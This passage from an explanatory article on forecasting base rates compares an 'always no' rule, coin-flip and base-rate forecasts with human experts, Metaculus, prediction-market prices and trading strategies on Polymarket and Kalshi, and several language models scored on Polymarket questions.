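Estimates of the share of Polymarket markets that resolve yes range from 26% to 40%, a wider gap than the differences between most of the platforms. This is partly because crypto markets make up 63% of Le's Polymarket sample and resolve yes 44.3% of the time. Without them, the yes share in Le's sample falls from 40.4% to 34%. Le's data also end nine months earlier, and Polymarket grew a great deal in 2026.

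### Early yeses and late noes

More generally, counting only resolved questions while others are still open overstates the share that resolve yes, because a by-date question can resolve yes on any day but normally has to wait for the deadline to resolve no. Suppose a platform opens 100 questions with ten-year deadlines, each about an event with a rate of 0.1 a year. After two years, about 18 will have resolved, all of them yes. Counting then would give a base rate of 100%, but the final figure would be about 63%.

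Any count taken while long-dated questions are still open is likely to be too high for this reason, probably including Grilo's 34%. The 29.1% for machine-generated questions avoids the problem because every deadline had passed before Bosse and colleagues resolved the set. A smaller weakness is that they used AI agents to resolve the questions. An expert who checked 100 of the answers found four errors, two of them on questions that should have had no answer.

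Filtering out some markets can raise the share that resolve no. The blog post on Manifold left out markets that lasted less than a week, and a market that closes in its first few days may well have closed because the event happened. A commenter objected that nobody can know a market's final lifespan or number of traders when making a forecast, and the blogger agreed.

### Horizon, topic and platform

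The clearest evidence on horizon comes from Fan and colleagues, who compared how often the events in the same geopolitical questions happened within a shorter and a longer period. They counted each group of questions once for every day on which it had usable prices. The event happened within seven days for 3.9% of these group-days, and by the last deadline for 33%. The sample has 12,573 group-days but only 45 underlying conflicts, so the percentages could be quite different in a calmer or more violent few years. The constant-hazard model also predicts a higher percentage over the longer period.

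Across different questions the pattern seems to reverse. On Manifold, newly opened markets have about the same Brier score whether they last for weeks or years, but the longer-lived ones have a lower skill score against the base-rate answer. The base-rate answer's own Brier score, b(1 − b), must therefore be lower for long-lived markets, so their yes share, b, is further from 50%. Since Manifold leans towards no overall, they probably resolve yes less often.

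This doesn't refute the model, because a market's lifespan isn't the same as its deadline. If a market is still open after a year, that is usually because its event didn't happen in the first eleven months. Settling the matter would require comparing the share of questions that resolved yes across different original deadlines, and none of the platform figures above are broken down that way. This breakdown would be hard to produce for Manifold, because the site replaces a market's closing date with its resolution date when the market resolves early.

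In ForkLog's *Polymarket’s Prediction Accuracy Rated at 94% by Expert*, Alex McCullough, who built a dashboard of the platform's record, says that long-term forecasts are more accurate. Here too, the reason could be foresight or a higher share of long-term markets resolving "no".

Topic matters more clearly. Here are the shares for five topics, using Le's figures for Kalshi and Polymarket and the blog post's for Manifold:

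| Topic | Kalshi | Polymarket | Manifold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 40.2% | 30.7% | 34.9% |
| Sports | 41.3% | 35.3% | 41.3% |
| Crypto | 40.7% | 44.3% | 39.6% |
| Finance | 37.7% | not available | 43.4% |
| Weather | 24.0% | not available | 35.9% |

Weather questions resolve yes far less often than any other topic on Kalshi, but about as often as the average question on Manifold. The weather itself is unlikely to be the reason. Kalshi's weather markets may divide the possible outcomes more finely, as Polymarket's do, but these figures aren't enough to confirm this.

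The range is wider among Manifold's 100 largest topics. Of the markets tagged as New Year's resolutions for 2024, 16.3% resolved yes, compared with 21.2% of those about wars and 48.2% of those about stocks. For AI markets the share was 31.8%, a little below the site's average. In two topics, more than half of the markets resolved yes, including 55.2% of those about deaths.

### Whether the rule holds

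Most questions resolved no in every platform-wide sample here, regardless of who wrote them. But the yes share was never below 25%, so always answering no got a worse Brier score than always answering 50% in every sample. The gap was smallest on Polymarket.

Always no beats the coin flip on some narrower sets, including Kalshi's weather markets, eight of Manifold's 100 largest topics (among them wars, geopolitics and AI safety), and questions about whether a particular geopolitical event will happen in the next seven days. For by-date questions in general, a good first guess is "probably not" rather than 0%. A constant 35% would have beaten both always no and the coin flip on every sample in the table of platforms, but that number is easy to pick after seeing the results.

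## Simple baselines against human forecasters

Forecasters who read the questions sometimes do no better than a rule that ignores them. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost 20 years testing this and published the results in the book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). About 280 economists, political scientists, journalists and others whose work involved some forecasting made roughly 28,000 predictions. In the basic format, which Collins describes in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, the expert split ten points among three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election.

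Tetlock compared the experts with several mechanical rules. The simplest, nicknamed the dart-throwing chimp, gives each of the three outcomes a 33% chance. A base-rate forecast gives each outcome a probability equal to how often it happened in comparable cases. An extrapolation rule predicts that the recent trend will continue, such as slow growth for a country whose economy has been growing slowly.

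The chimp is harder to beat than the coin-flip answer. Exactly one of the three outcomes happens, so if we treat them as three yes/no questions, the base rate is one third and 33% is the best constant answer. It always scores 0.222, compared with 0.25 for the coin flip and 0.333 for always answering no.

Gardner and Tetlock (2011), in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance*, report that the average expert was slightly more accurate than the dart-throwing chimp (random guessing) and slightly less accurate than extrapolation. Formal statistical models were the most accurate. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, recall that experts also had trouble beating base rates on leadership changes, policy changes and economic indicators. They complain, however, that reviewers exaggerated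 how badly the experts did. The experts beat the chimp on average and easily beat a group of Berkeley undergraduates.

Experts who explained most things with one big idea, whom Tetlock called hedgehogs, clearly lost to the chimp. Foxes, who used many kinds of evidence and were less sure of themselves, beat the chimp and sometimes the extrapolation rule. LeCompte's review, also titled *Expert Political Judgment*, reports that forecasters generally gave change too high a probability, and that hedgehogs did so more than foxes. On by-date questions where yes means a change, this mistake helps the always-no baseline.

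Collins concludes that political observers who know the base rates should predict the most common outcome. That maximizes accuracy but can do badly under the Brier score. If the three outcomes happen 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, giving those probabilities scores 0.207, while giving 100% to the most common one scores 0.333, which is worse than the chimp. Giving 100% to the most common outcome beats the chimp only if that outcome happens more than two thirds of the time.

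The economist Bryan Caplan objected at Econlib (2007) that Tetlock's questions were too hard for experts and too easy for chimps. Tetlock had deliberately left out "dumb questions" and offered only reasonable answer options. As Collins notes, nobody could waste points on GDP growing by a million per cent. Such options would have helped experts a lot against the chimp, but not against an extrapolation rule, which would not have chosen them either.

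### Always no on nuclear weapons and borders

Tetlock's project also included a few by-date questions with very distant deadlines. In 1988 and 1997, forecasters gave the chance that each of 21 countries or groups would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also answered 40 questions about changes to national borders. The last deadlines passed in 2022, and Tetlock and colleagues compared the forecasts with always no, which they call "predict no change", and with the base-rate answer for each period. These are the Brier scores:

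| Topic and deadline | Resolved yes | Always no | Base-rate answer | Non-specialists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear, 10 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear, 25 years | 12% | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
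| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Human forecasters scored better than a constant answer of "no" on every set of questions except the five-year nuclear ones, where only one of the 42 resolved yes. About 65% of all the forecasts were 0%, partly because the scale went up in ten-point steps and the instructions were to round very small chances down. The forecasters' better scores came from knowing which questions needed a probability above zero. Specialists gave an average of 72% to the nuclear declarations that happened within 25 years, and 9% to those that didn't. On border questions, specialists did no better than the other forecasters.

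The specialists' lead over always answering no is larger under the log score. Tetlock and colleagues replaced every 0% forecast with 1% to avoid infinite losses. A constant 1% forecast would have a log loss of about 0.37 on the nuclear questions and 0.70 on the border questions, compared with 0.12 and 0.34 for the specialists. On the border questions, it would do slightly worse than a constant 50% forecast.

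These results are better than Tetlock led people to expect. In a class for Edge (2015), he said that it is very hard to do much better than the chimp five years out, and that people who do still don't beat simple extrapolation. But the study is small. Only 15 specialists answered the nuclear questions, and all the yes outcomes came from India, Pakistan and North Korea, counted again for each deadline and each round of forecasts. Tetlock and colleagues also chose topics where between 5% and 25% of the questions resolved yes over 25 years, and left out implausible candidates such as Iceland and Fiji. Including them would have moved the score for always answering "no" closer to zero.

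### The rule of succession on Metaculus

Metaculus has far more questions than Tetlock's archive. Grilo used them in April 2023 to find out how well someone could forecast knowing only a question's category and how earlier questions in that category had resolved. The forecast is

p₀ = (1 + number resolved yes) / (2 + number resolved)

This is Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary yes and one imaginary no to the record. With no record, it gives 50%. If three out of ten earlier questions resolved yes, it gives 4/12, or 33%. Grilo counted the questions that shared at least one category with the new one and had already resolved when it opened, so p₀ varies from question to question. The method is similar to giving a constant answer, but it doesn't use hindsight.

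Grilo tried two versions. The constant version keeps p₀ from the day the question opens until it closes. The linear version moves from p₀ to 0% if p₀ is below 50%, or to 100% if it is above. If p₀ is exactly 50%, it stays there.

Both versions and the Metaculus crowd are scored by their squared error, averaged over the question's whole life. Averaging doesn't change the score of a fixed forecast. For a forecast that falls linearly from p₀ to 0%, the average is p₀²/3 if the question resolves no and 1 − p₀ + p₀²/3 if it resolves yes. Starting from 40%, that is 0.053 for a no and 0.653 for a yes, while a forecaster who stayed at 40% would get 0.16 for a no and 0.36 for a yes. Sliding from 40% therefore gives a better average score only if fewer than about 27% of such questions resolve yes.

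The table also has Metaculus's own weighted forecast, which gives more weight to people with good records and pushes the result away from 50%:

| Questions | Constant version | Linear version | Crowd | Weighted forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.247 | 0.291 | 0.127 | 0.122 |
| All AI categories | 0.248 | 0.285 | 0.210 | 0.160 |
| "AI Milestones" (7 questions) | 0.200 | 0.220 | 0.219 | 0.091 |
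| "AI ambiguity series" (7 questions) | 0.144 | 0.048 | 0.203 | 0.051 |

On the full set, the constant version is barely better than a coin flip and the linear version is worse. Grilo doesn't score the two simplest constants. Since 34.0% of the questions resolved yes, always answering no gets a Brier score of 0.340, the worst of all these forecasts, and always answering with the base rate gets 0.224. The crowd's score of 0.127 is 43% lower than the base-rate score.

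Some of that lead comes from the crowd's ability to update on news while a question is open, which a constant forecast can't do. But even a tenth of the way through a question's life, the crowd scored 0.160, well ahead of every constant. The crowd's scores also cover 1,735 questions, whereas the baselines cover 1,372 because Grilo left out question groups, but this difference can't explain the gap. Even if the crowd had been perfect on all 363 extra questions, it would have averaged 0.161 on the rest.

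### Why the rule loses to the base-rate answer

The rule of succession adjusts its forecasts as questions resolve, but forecasting 34% every time would have scored 0.023 better. The obvious reason is that nobody knew that number in advance. Suppose each question independently has a 34% chance of resolving yes. The rule forecasts 50% on the first question, for an expected score of 0.25. Its second forecast is 67% if the first question resolves yes, which is much too high, and 33% if it resolves no, which is about right. Averaged over both cases, the second forecast has an expected score of 0.261, worse than the first. The expected score falls to 0.247 after six resolved questions and to 0.229 after 50.

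Grilo's 0.247 is about what the rule should score if a typical question had only six predecessors. Questions in popular categories must often have had more, so the rule probably had other problems too. A category's past questions may differ from its new ones, and the questions already resolved on a young platform will include too many that resolved yes early.

The linear version's failure is more surprising, because a forecast should also fall as the deadline approaches under the constant-hazard model. But in that model, if the event happens halfway through, the question ends then, with the forecast only partway down. Grilo's formula penalizes every question that resolves yes for the full decline to 0%. The forecast also reaches zero when the question closes, which isn't necessarily the event's deadline. Grilo attributes the poor result to pushing forecasts to extremes without a good reason.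 Even starting from a perfect 34%, the linear decline would have scored 0.263.

### The AI questions

The crowd's lead over the constant baseline was much smaller on AI questions. It scored 0.210 against the baseline's 0.248, a lead of 0.038, compared with 0.120 on all questions. The AI question counts date from 2023 and are small, with 64 for the crowd and 56 for the baselines.

To compare the crowd with true constants, it helps to know how many of the AI questions resolved yes. The two versions of the rule give a rough answer. When a question resolves the way p₀ leans, the linear version scores exactly a third of what the constant version does. When it goes the other way, the linear version scores between 0.5 and 0.67 more than that third. On the AI questions a third of 0.248 is 0.083, and the linear version scored 0.202 more than this, so between 30% and 40% of the questions went against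 the lean. If p₀ was nearly always below 50%, those are the yeses. (The same calculation on all questions gives 31% to 42%, and the true figure was 34.0%.)

With 30% to 40% of the AI questions resolving yes, always answering no would have scored between 0.30 and 0.40, and always answering the base rate would have scored between 0.21 and 0.24. The crowd was therefore clearly better than always answering no, but may have been no better than answering the base rate. The weighted forecast scored 0.160, which was better than both constant answers.

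On the seven "AI Milestones" questions, the crowd scored 0.219, worse than the constant version's 0.200. This is weak evidence against the crowd, because the gap totals only 0.13 across the seven questions, which is what a forecaster loses by saying 60% instead of 48% about one event that doesn't happen. Two of the seven seem to have resolved yes, so always answering no scores 0.286. If one of those two had resolved no, always answering no would have scored 0.143 and beaten most of the entries in that row of the table.

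The other set of seven, the "AI ambiguity series", shows how much luck can affect scores on a small set of questions. The linear version's score is a third of the constant version's, so all seven questions resolved to the answer the rule gave the higher probability, almost certainly no. In that case, always answering no would have earned a perfect score of zero, while the crowd scored 0.203. But if questions resolve yes 34% of the time and independently of each other, seven in a row will resolve no about 5% of the time, so someone who looks through enough small categories will find one like this.

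### The "near chance" dispute

Metaculus published a review of its AI record in 2023, partly to answer a claim that its yes/no forecasts on AI were "near chance". That claim was based on a crowd score of 0.237 from a small subset of the questions. On all 64 resolved yes/no questions, with 10,497 forecasts from 2,052 people, the crowd scored 0.207 and the weighted forecast 0.182, against 0.25 for always saying 50%. The crowd's score is close to the one in Grilo's table, but the weighted forecast's is noticeably worse than the 0.160 given there. The two counts used slightly different lists of categories.

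Whether 0.207 is good depends on how hard the questions were. Grilo equates the crowd's 0.210 with giving 45.8% to every event that didn't happen and 54.2% to every event that did, which sounds useless. Metaculus replies that even a perfectly calibrated forecaster scores worse than 0.207 on events with a chance between about 30% and 70%. Its staff simulated the outcomes many times, assuming that the crowd's average probability for each question was exactly right. The simulated score was worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time, so the real score gave no reason to think the crowd was badly calibrated.

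This is a fair defence of the crowd's calibration, but it doesn't establish that the crowd knew much about AI, because a base-rate answer is perfectly calibrated too. If 29% of the questions had resolved yes, answering 29% to all of them would have scored about 0.207 without anyone reading the questions. A similar test, in a Metaculus Journal post by a Metaculus employee, has the same problem. It compares a forecaster's actual score with the score they should expect if their probabilities are right. Someone who says 50% every time expects 0.25 and gets 0.25, so they pass perfectly. The post calls the 50% forecaster a natural baseline but "not very helpful".

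Metaculus did better on numerical questions, such as the year in which something will happen. Forecasters answer these with a probability distribution, and the review averaged the Brier score over every possible cut-off ("will it be below 10?", "will it be below 11?" and so on). Over 88 AI questions, the crowd scored 0.096 and the weighted forecast 0.103, against 0.172 for spreading the probability evenly over the allowed range. That is a big lead, but the even spread is the numerical equivalent of a coin flip, and a forecaster who knew roughly where such answers usually fall would be harder to beat.

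Metaculus's track record from about the same time also breaks the scores down by how long before resolution the forecast stood. For the questions filed under artificial intelligence:

| Time before resolution | Questions | Crowd | Weighted forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| At resolution | 46 | 0.198 | 0.128 |
| 1 month | 40 | 0.205 | 0.142 |
| 6 months | 21 | 0.240 | 0.119 |
| 1 year | 13 | 0.254 | 0.107 |

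A year ahead, the crowd did slightly worse on AI questions than a constant 50% forecast, though it scored 0.145 on the 334 questions of all kinds that had been open that long. The weighted forecast appears to improve at longer lead times, but the rows cover different questions. The last row includes only questions that stayed open for at least a year, and across Metaculus as a whole, longer-lived questions resolved yes somewhat less often (a correlation of −0.13). Always answering no would have beaten the crowd on the 13 AI questions in that row if three or fewer resolved yes, and the weighted forecast if at most one did.

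## Always no against prediction-market prices

A market price should be harder to beat than a single forecaster, because traders know about base rates too. If three quarters of similar questions have resolved no and a yes share still costs 50 cents, traders can profit by buying No until the price moves. We can check how well this works by comparing the Brier scores of the market price and a constant 0% forecast, or by calculating whether buying a No share in every market would have made money. Always no can have a much worse Brier score than the price and still make a profit.

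### Accuracy

For each of Manifold's 100 largest topics, *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?* gives the yes share and the skill score of the price against the base-rate answer at three times: three days after the market opened, halfway through its life, and three days before it resolved. Converting the skill scores back into Brier scores gives these results for five topics:

| Topic | Markets | Always no | Base-rate answer | Price after 3 days | Price at midpoint | Price 3 days before resolution |
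|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 4,215 | 0.318 | 0.217 | 0.181 | 0.149 | 0.079 |
| Technical AI timelines | 962 | 0.368 | 0.233 | 0.196 | 0.164 | 0.086 |
| AI safety | 464 | 0.244 | 0.184 | 0.164 | 0.134 | 0.063 |
| Wars | 1,191 | 0.212 | 0.167 | 0.152 | 0.110 | 0.051 |
| New Year's resolutions, 2024 | 6,082 | 0.163 | 0.136 | 0.174 | 0.117 | 0.035 |

The last column overstates the market's forecasting accuracy, because the news may already be out three days before a market resolves. The price after three days is a fairer test, and it still easily beats always no on AI questions. Its lead over the base-rate answer is much smaller, at 0.036.

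Always no beat the early price on only one of the 100 topics, New Year's resolutions. If 36% of questions resolve yes, as on Manifold overall, always no beats the price only when the price's Brier score is more than 56% higher than the base-rate answer's. The blog post found that early prices did worse than the base-rate answer in thinly traded markets many months from resolving, but this doesn't mean that always no would have beaten the price there.

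In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) collected 208 Manifold questions with at least 75 traders each. Of these, 107 resolved yes, so always no scores 0.514, about twice as bad as always answering 50%. The closing price scored 0.098, and the price in September 2024 scored 0.204. All but 27 questions were still open at that point. A few had no trades yet and were included in the average at their opening price, which is usually 50%.

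Douven also reports a score of 0.132 for prices in August 2025, but 156 of the questions had resolved by then, so their last available price was the closing price. If those 156 scored 0.098, like the full set, the 52 still unresolved scored about 0.23. On that assumption, the market did only slightly better on the unresolved questions than a constant forecast of 50%. Always no would have done worse than either if about half of those questions resolved yes.

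*Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (Qiu and Qiu, 2026) covers markets on the daily maximum temperature in ten cities. Each day's market usually has 7 to 11 temperature ranges, and exactly one resolves yes. If we add up the squared errors over the ranges, always no scores 1 and the base-rate answer scores between 0.86 and 0.91. Prices from the last two days before the temperature peaked, scaled to add up to 100%, scored 0.70 on 310 of these markets in July 2026.

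### What a No share earns

A No share pays a dollar if the question resolves no. The expected gain from buying one is

gain per No share = (share resolving no) − (price paid)

If 73% of questions resolve no and a No share costs 73 cents, someone who always buys No breaks even on average, before fees. At 75 cents, the buyer loses an average of 2 cents per share despite being right almost three times out of four. Trading fees add almost a cent to the cost of a No share bought at 73 cents, at the 5% fee rate that Qiu and Qiu use for Polymarket's weather markets.

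Buying one No share in every market earns, before costs, an average per share of the mean yes price minus the fraction of markets that resolve yes. The strategy is therefore profitable only if yes is overpriced on average. The gain doesn't depend on how well the prices separate likely events from unlikely ones, which is most of what the Brier score rewards.

The two tests can give very different results on Manifold. The blog post found that prices were too high by an average of about 8 percentage points early on, 6 points at the midpoint and 1 point three days before resolution. Adding 8 points to every forecast of a calibrated forecaster raises the expected Brier score by only 0.0064 (0.08²). But if Manifold used real money, the same 8 points would be worth an average of 8 cents per No share.

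The true early bias is probably smaller than 8 points, because leaving out the shortest-lived markets lowers the yes share and makes the remaining prices look too high. The blogger also suspects that the New Year's resolutions account for much of the bias. Chen and colleagues found that markets people created about their own goals were too optimistic, but correcting this bias improved the Brier score of the final prices by only 1.5%.

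On Douven's questions, the average closing price of Yes was 53%, and 51.4% of the questions resolved yes. Buying No on every question would have gained about 1.6 cents per share, even though always answering no had a very poor Brier score. With only 208 questions, chance alone could easily produce a gain that large.

A rule can win most of its trades and still lose money. Qiu and Qiu tested two rules for buying No in the July weather markets. The first was to buy No on temperature ranges where Yes cost 10 cents or less, between 30 and 48 hours before the peak. Of its 11,924 trades, 97.8% won, but together they lost 0.13% of the money staked before fees and 0.23% after. The second was to buy No when Yes cost 75 to 95 cents in the last 12 hours. Only 20.7% of its 184 trades won, but they made 51% after fees because each win paid several times the stake. The second result is very uncertain (the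 95% range runs from 2% to 103%), and neither calculation includes the gap between buying and selling prices.

### Sterling Crispin's bot

In April 2026, the artist and former Apple researcher Sterling Crispin published a trading bot called "Nothing Ever Happens", which buys only No shares on Polymarket. Protos quotes Crispin as asking, "Why predict the future when 73.4% of all Polymarkets resolve as No?" Crispin also acknowledged that the bot has to pay less than 73 cents per share in the long run. By default it pays at most 65 cents, and it looks for new markets where No costs closer to 50 cents.

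Across all markets, 73.4% resolve no, but that includes many where No already costs 95 cents, which the bot never buys. Its own win rate can therefore be lower than the 73.4% that would earn it 8.4 cents per share at a price of 65 cents. Suppose there are 100 markets with accurate prices. In 50 of them, No costs 90 cents and 45 resolve no. In the other 50, yes is more likely, so No costs 56 cents and 28 resolve no. Overall, 73% resolve no, but a bot with a 65-cent cap buys only in the second group, where it wins 56% of the time and breaks even before fees.

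The best argument for the bot is that prices in new markets don't mean much. On Manifold, early prices cluster around 50%, and some of them probably reflect a lack of trading. If nobody has thought about a question, No at 50 cents could be a bargain. But somebody has to sell the bot those shares, and the people most willing to sell No at 50 cents include those who have read the question and expect a yes.

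Protos says in its headline that Crispin "keeps losing money", but the article gives no figure for the losses. It reports only that a dashboard screenshot showed a portfolio of $2,859, mostly for demonstration. Crispin had told people not to expect profits, and the code carries a warning that it is for entertainment only. A loss of unknown size on a small account is weak evidence about whether the strategy works. Protos also cites an analysis by Andrey Sergeenkov, which found that 84.1% of 2.5 million Polymarket wallets had lost money, so a bot that broke even would have done better than most traders.

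Trading also became more expensive shortly before the bot's release. According to OddsReference's *Inside Kalshi's Crypto Binary Options* (2026), Polymarket announced fees for all its market categories on March 23, less than three weeks before Crispin released the code.

### Overpriced long shots

Betting markets have a well-known flaw, the favorite–longshot bias, in which unlikely outcomes cost too much and likely ones too little. In a market on an unlikely event, Yes is the long shot and No is the favorite, so this bias should help someone who buys No.

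The bias is clear on Kalshi. In *Makers and Takers*, Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026) collected 156,986 yes prices for 46,282 contracts, all from the last ten days before each market closed. Across both sides of each trade, people who bought shares for less than 10 cents lost over 60% of their money. In *The microstructure of wealth transfer in prediction markets*, jonbecker found a milder bias across 72.1 million Kalshi trades, where 5-cent contracts won 4.18% of the time.

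A loss of 60% on a cheap share is a small gain for whoever holds the other side. If a 5-cent share wins 2% of the time, its buyer loses 60%, but the person who paid 95 cents for the opposite share makes only 3 cents, or 3.2%. Bürgi and colleagues fitted a straight line to the profit on yes shares at different prices. Reversing it gives the profit on No, and Kalshi's fee formula at the time, 7 cents × P × (1 − P) for a share costing P dollars, gives the cost of accepting an offer:

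| Yes price | No price | Gain on No before fees | Fee | Gain after fees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4¢ | 96¢ | 1.60¢ | 0.27¢ | 1.33¢ |
| 10¢ | 90¢ | 1.40¢ | 0.63¢ | 0.77¢ |
| 30¢ | 70¢ | 0.72¢ | 1.47¢ | −0.75¢ |
| 50¢ | 50¢ | 0.04¢ | 1.75¢ | −1.71¢ |

On these figures, the gain exceeds the fee only when Yes costs less than about 19 cents. Crispin's bot buys No only when Yes costs at least 35 cents, which is outside that range. Even in the table's best row, the gain depends on buying No at the price of the last trade. Kalshi's prices move in whole cents, and a buyer who pays one cent more keeps only a third of a cent.

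The evidence from Polymarket is more mixed. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe analyzed 588 million trades up to March 2026. Shares bought below 10 cents lost 6.3% if every market counts equally and 19.3% if every dollar counts equally, though the uncertainty range for the second figure includes zero. If related markets are grouped into events and every event counts equally, the same purchases gained 4.1%. Long shots did worse in events with many separate markets, and counting every market equally gives those events more weight.

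Shares bought at 90 cents or more made a profit of less than 1% under all three methods. With every market counted equally, the gain was 0.28%, or about a quarter of a cent on a 95-cent share. A 5% fee rate of the kind Qiu and Qiu use would take almost all of that.

### When yes itself is overpriced

Some Kalshi traders seem to overpay for yes shares, whether or not the shares are long shots. Bartlett and O'Hara (2026), in *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, separate "single-name" markets, about one company or person, from "broad-based" markets on things like inflation or stock indices. Yes was the outcome for 30.9% of trades in single-name markets and 38.4% in broad-based ones. They measured overpricing using the average price over the first 80% of each market's trading life, before prices had moved close to the outcome.

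Yes was overpriced by an average of 4.5 percentage points in 6,386 single-name markets, but by only 0.2 points in 114,802 broad-based markets. The single-name bias appeared at every price level and was largest in the middle, where yes shares priced in the forties won only 37% of the time. This supports Crispin's rule, which is to buy in that price range, though the evidence comes from a different platform and one kind of market.

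One of the single-name markets asked whether the actor Mark Wahlberg would attend the 2026 Super Bowl. Traders who accepted yes offers paid an average of 29 cents for shares that turned out to be worthless, and the people on the other side of the market's trades made $1.18 million in total.

A buyer who accepts the current No offer doesn't get the full 4.5-cent edge. Bartlett and O'Hara put the average half-spread, the gap between the price a trader pays and the midpoint of the buying and selling prices, at about 3 cents. Kalshi's fee for accepting an offer can add as much as 1.75 cents. Together, these costs could eliminate the edge.

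### Distant deadlines

A distant deadline is another source of error in prices. Page and Clemen studied more than 500,000 trades in 1,787 markets on Intrade, an older prediction market. A 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Prediction Markets Are Structurally Inaccurate When Forecasting Democratic Decline*, reports that they found prices were off by 4.7 to 10.9 percentage points with more than 100 days to go, too high for unlikely events and too low for likely ones. Prices were reasonably accurate closer to the deadline.

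Page and Clemen's explanation is that traders discount money they will receive later. Suppose an event has a 3% chance of happening within two years, and a trader could earn 4% a year in a savings account. A No share will pay 97 cents on average, but it is worth buying today only below 97 / 1.04², or about 90 cents. The Yes price can therefore stay at 10%, more than three times the true probability, because buying No at that price would earn no more than the savings account.

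The same calculation gives an error of only about one point for a deadline 100 days away. Interest at 4% can explain the Intrade figures only if many of the markets had more than a year left. Otherwise, traders must have wanted a much higher return, or something else also made long shots too expensive.

Locked-up money is not the whole explanation. Bürgi and colleagues found the bias on Kalshi on each of the last ten days before closing, when traders give up very little interest on their money. A commenter on the forum post pointed out that Manifold had a loan system for a long time, which should have reduced the problem there, yet its early prices were still too high.

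In September 2025, Polymarket began paying 4% a year on long-term political and geopolitical positions to try to fix this incentive. In the example above, that would exactly cancel the lost interest and make buying No at 90 cents worthwhile. More money in a market may also help. An essay in Asterisk found that markets with more trading were more accurate if they lasted at least 90 days, but found no significant relationship in shorter ones.

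### Whether any profit is left

Some profit seems to remain, mostly for people who post their own offers and wait for someone to accept them. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found that on Polymarket, with every market counted equally, buyers of shares at 90 cents or more made 0.64% if they had posted the offer and lost 0.46% if they had accepted someone else's. On Kalshi, people who posted offers for shares costing at least 50 cents made 2.6% on average. That is a good return for a few days, but it predates the fees Kalshi began charging these buyers in 2025, and returns on individual purchases had a standard deviation of 33%.

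The losses can be large compared with the gains. In December 2021, a Kalshi market on whether Germany would have more than 35,000 COVID cases was trading at 3% a week before the Omicron variant hit, and it resolved yes. A trader who bought No at 97 cents would have needed 33 wins of 3 cents each to recover the money. The sums available are also small. The median Kalshi contract in Bürgi and colleagues' sample attracted $8,982 in total.

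Bartlett and O'Hara studied the traders best placed to profit from overpriced yes shares, those who took the No side whenever somebody accepted a yes offer in a single-name market. Across 14,988 markets, these traders made $9.91 million before fees, compared with $4.58 million from taking both sides. But their results varied more than three times as much from market to market, and the worst fifth of their markets all resolved yes. Taking both sides gave a better return for the risk, because cheap yes shares paid off in the markets where No lost.

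## Language models against the base rate

A language model given only a question's text has no news or market price to work from. It can still score fairly well if its training data reflect how often such events happen, since answering 30% every time beats a coin-flip forecast of 50% on most platforms. The base-rate answer already includes that knowledge, so to beat it a model has to distinguish more likely events from less likely ones.

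### Six models and 3,000 questions

Li and colleagues drew 3,000 yes/no questions on nine topics from more than 600,000 resolved Polymarket markets. They gave the bare question to four of Anthropic's Claude models and two of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models and asked for a probability. Half the questions had resolved by the end of 2024, so the outcomes may have been in the Claude models' training data. The other half resolved on or after June 30, 2025. On those, the base-rate answer scores 0.216 and the models did as follows:

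| Model | Brier score | Lead over always no | Lead over the coin flip | Lead over the base-rate answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.183 | 0.13 | 0.067 | 0.033 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.186 | 0.13 | 0.064 | 0.030 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.189 | 0.13 | 0.061 | 0.028 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.192 | 0.12 | 0.058 | 0.024 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.210 | 0.11 | 0.040 | 0.006 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.234 | 0.08 | 0.016 | −0.018 |

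Li and colleagues don't report what share of questions resolved yes, so the always-no column uses the earlier estimate of about 32%, which gives always no a score of about 0.32. The only other share that fits the base-rate score is 68%, which is very unlikely because *Hindcast* found that 83% of 3,427 Polymarket markets with a Yes or No outcome resolved no.

All six models beat always no and the coin flip, but only the four Claude models clearly beat the base-rate answer, which is 32% every time. Qwen 32B's lead over the base-rate answer is within the margin of error, and Qwen 7B did significantly worse than it. The base-rate answer's own lead over always no is about three quarters as large as that of the best model, Opus 4.1.

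Nobody could have known in advance that 32% of the newer half of the questions would resolve yes, but an estimate from the older half would have done almost as well. The base-rate answer scores 0.233 on the older half, which implies that about 37% of those questions resolved yes. Answering 37% on every question in the newer half would have scored 0.219, only 0.003 worse than answering 32%.

A more demanding baseline would use a separate base rate for each topic. Polymarket's weather listings average almost eight markets each, and if one in eight resolves yes, a constant forecast of 13% scores about 0.11. Opus 4.1's score of 0.123 on 115 weather questions is far below 0.216, but it may reflect only the low base rate for weather questions.

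Newer Claude models were no better than older ones. On the same questions, Opus 4.6 did slightly but significantly worse than Opus 4.1, by 0.009. The Claude models also tended to do badly on the same questions, with an average correlation of 0.75 between their squared errors. Li and colleagues attribute this to the models making similar, hedged forecasts.

The dividing line of June 2025 is too early for some of these models. Sonnet 4.6's training data run to January 2026, and at least 480 of the 1,152 newer questions it answered had resolved by then. This probably doesn't explain the Claude models' lead, because Opus 4.1 scored best and its data end in March 2025. A bigger limitation is that none of the six models could search, and all are older than today's leading models. Li and colleagues also had no market prices from which to estimate how much better a forecaster could have done.

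### Nel's Kalshi study

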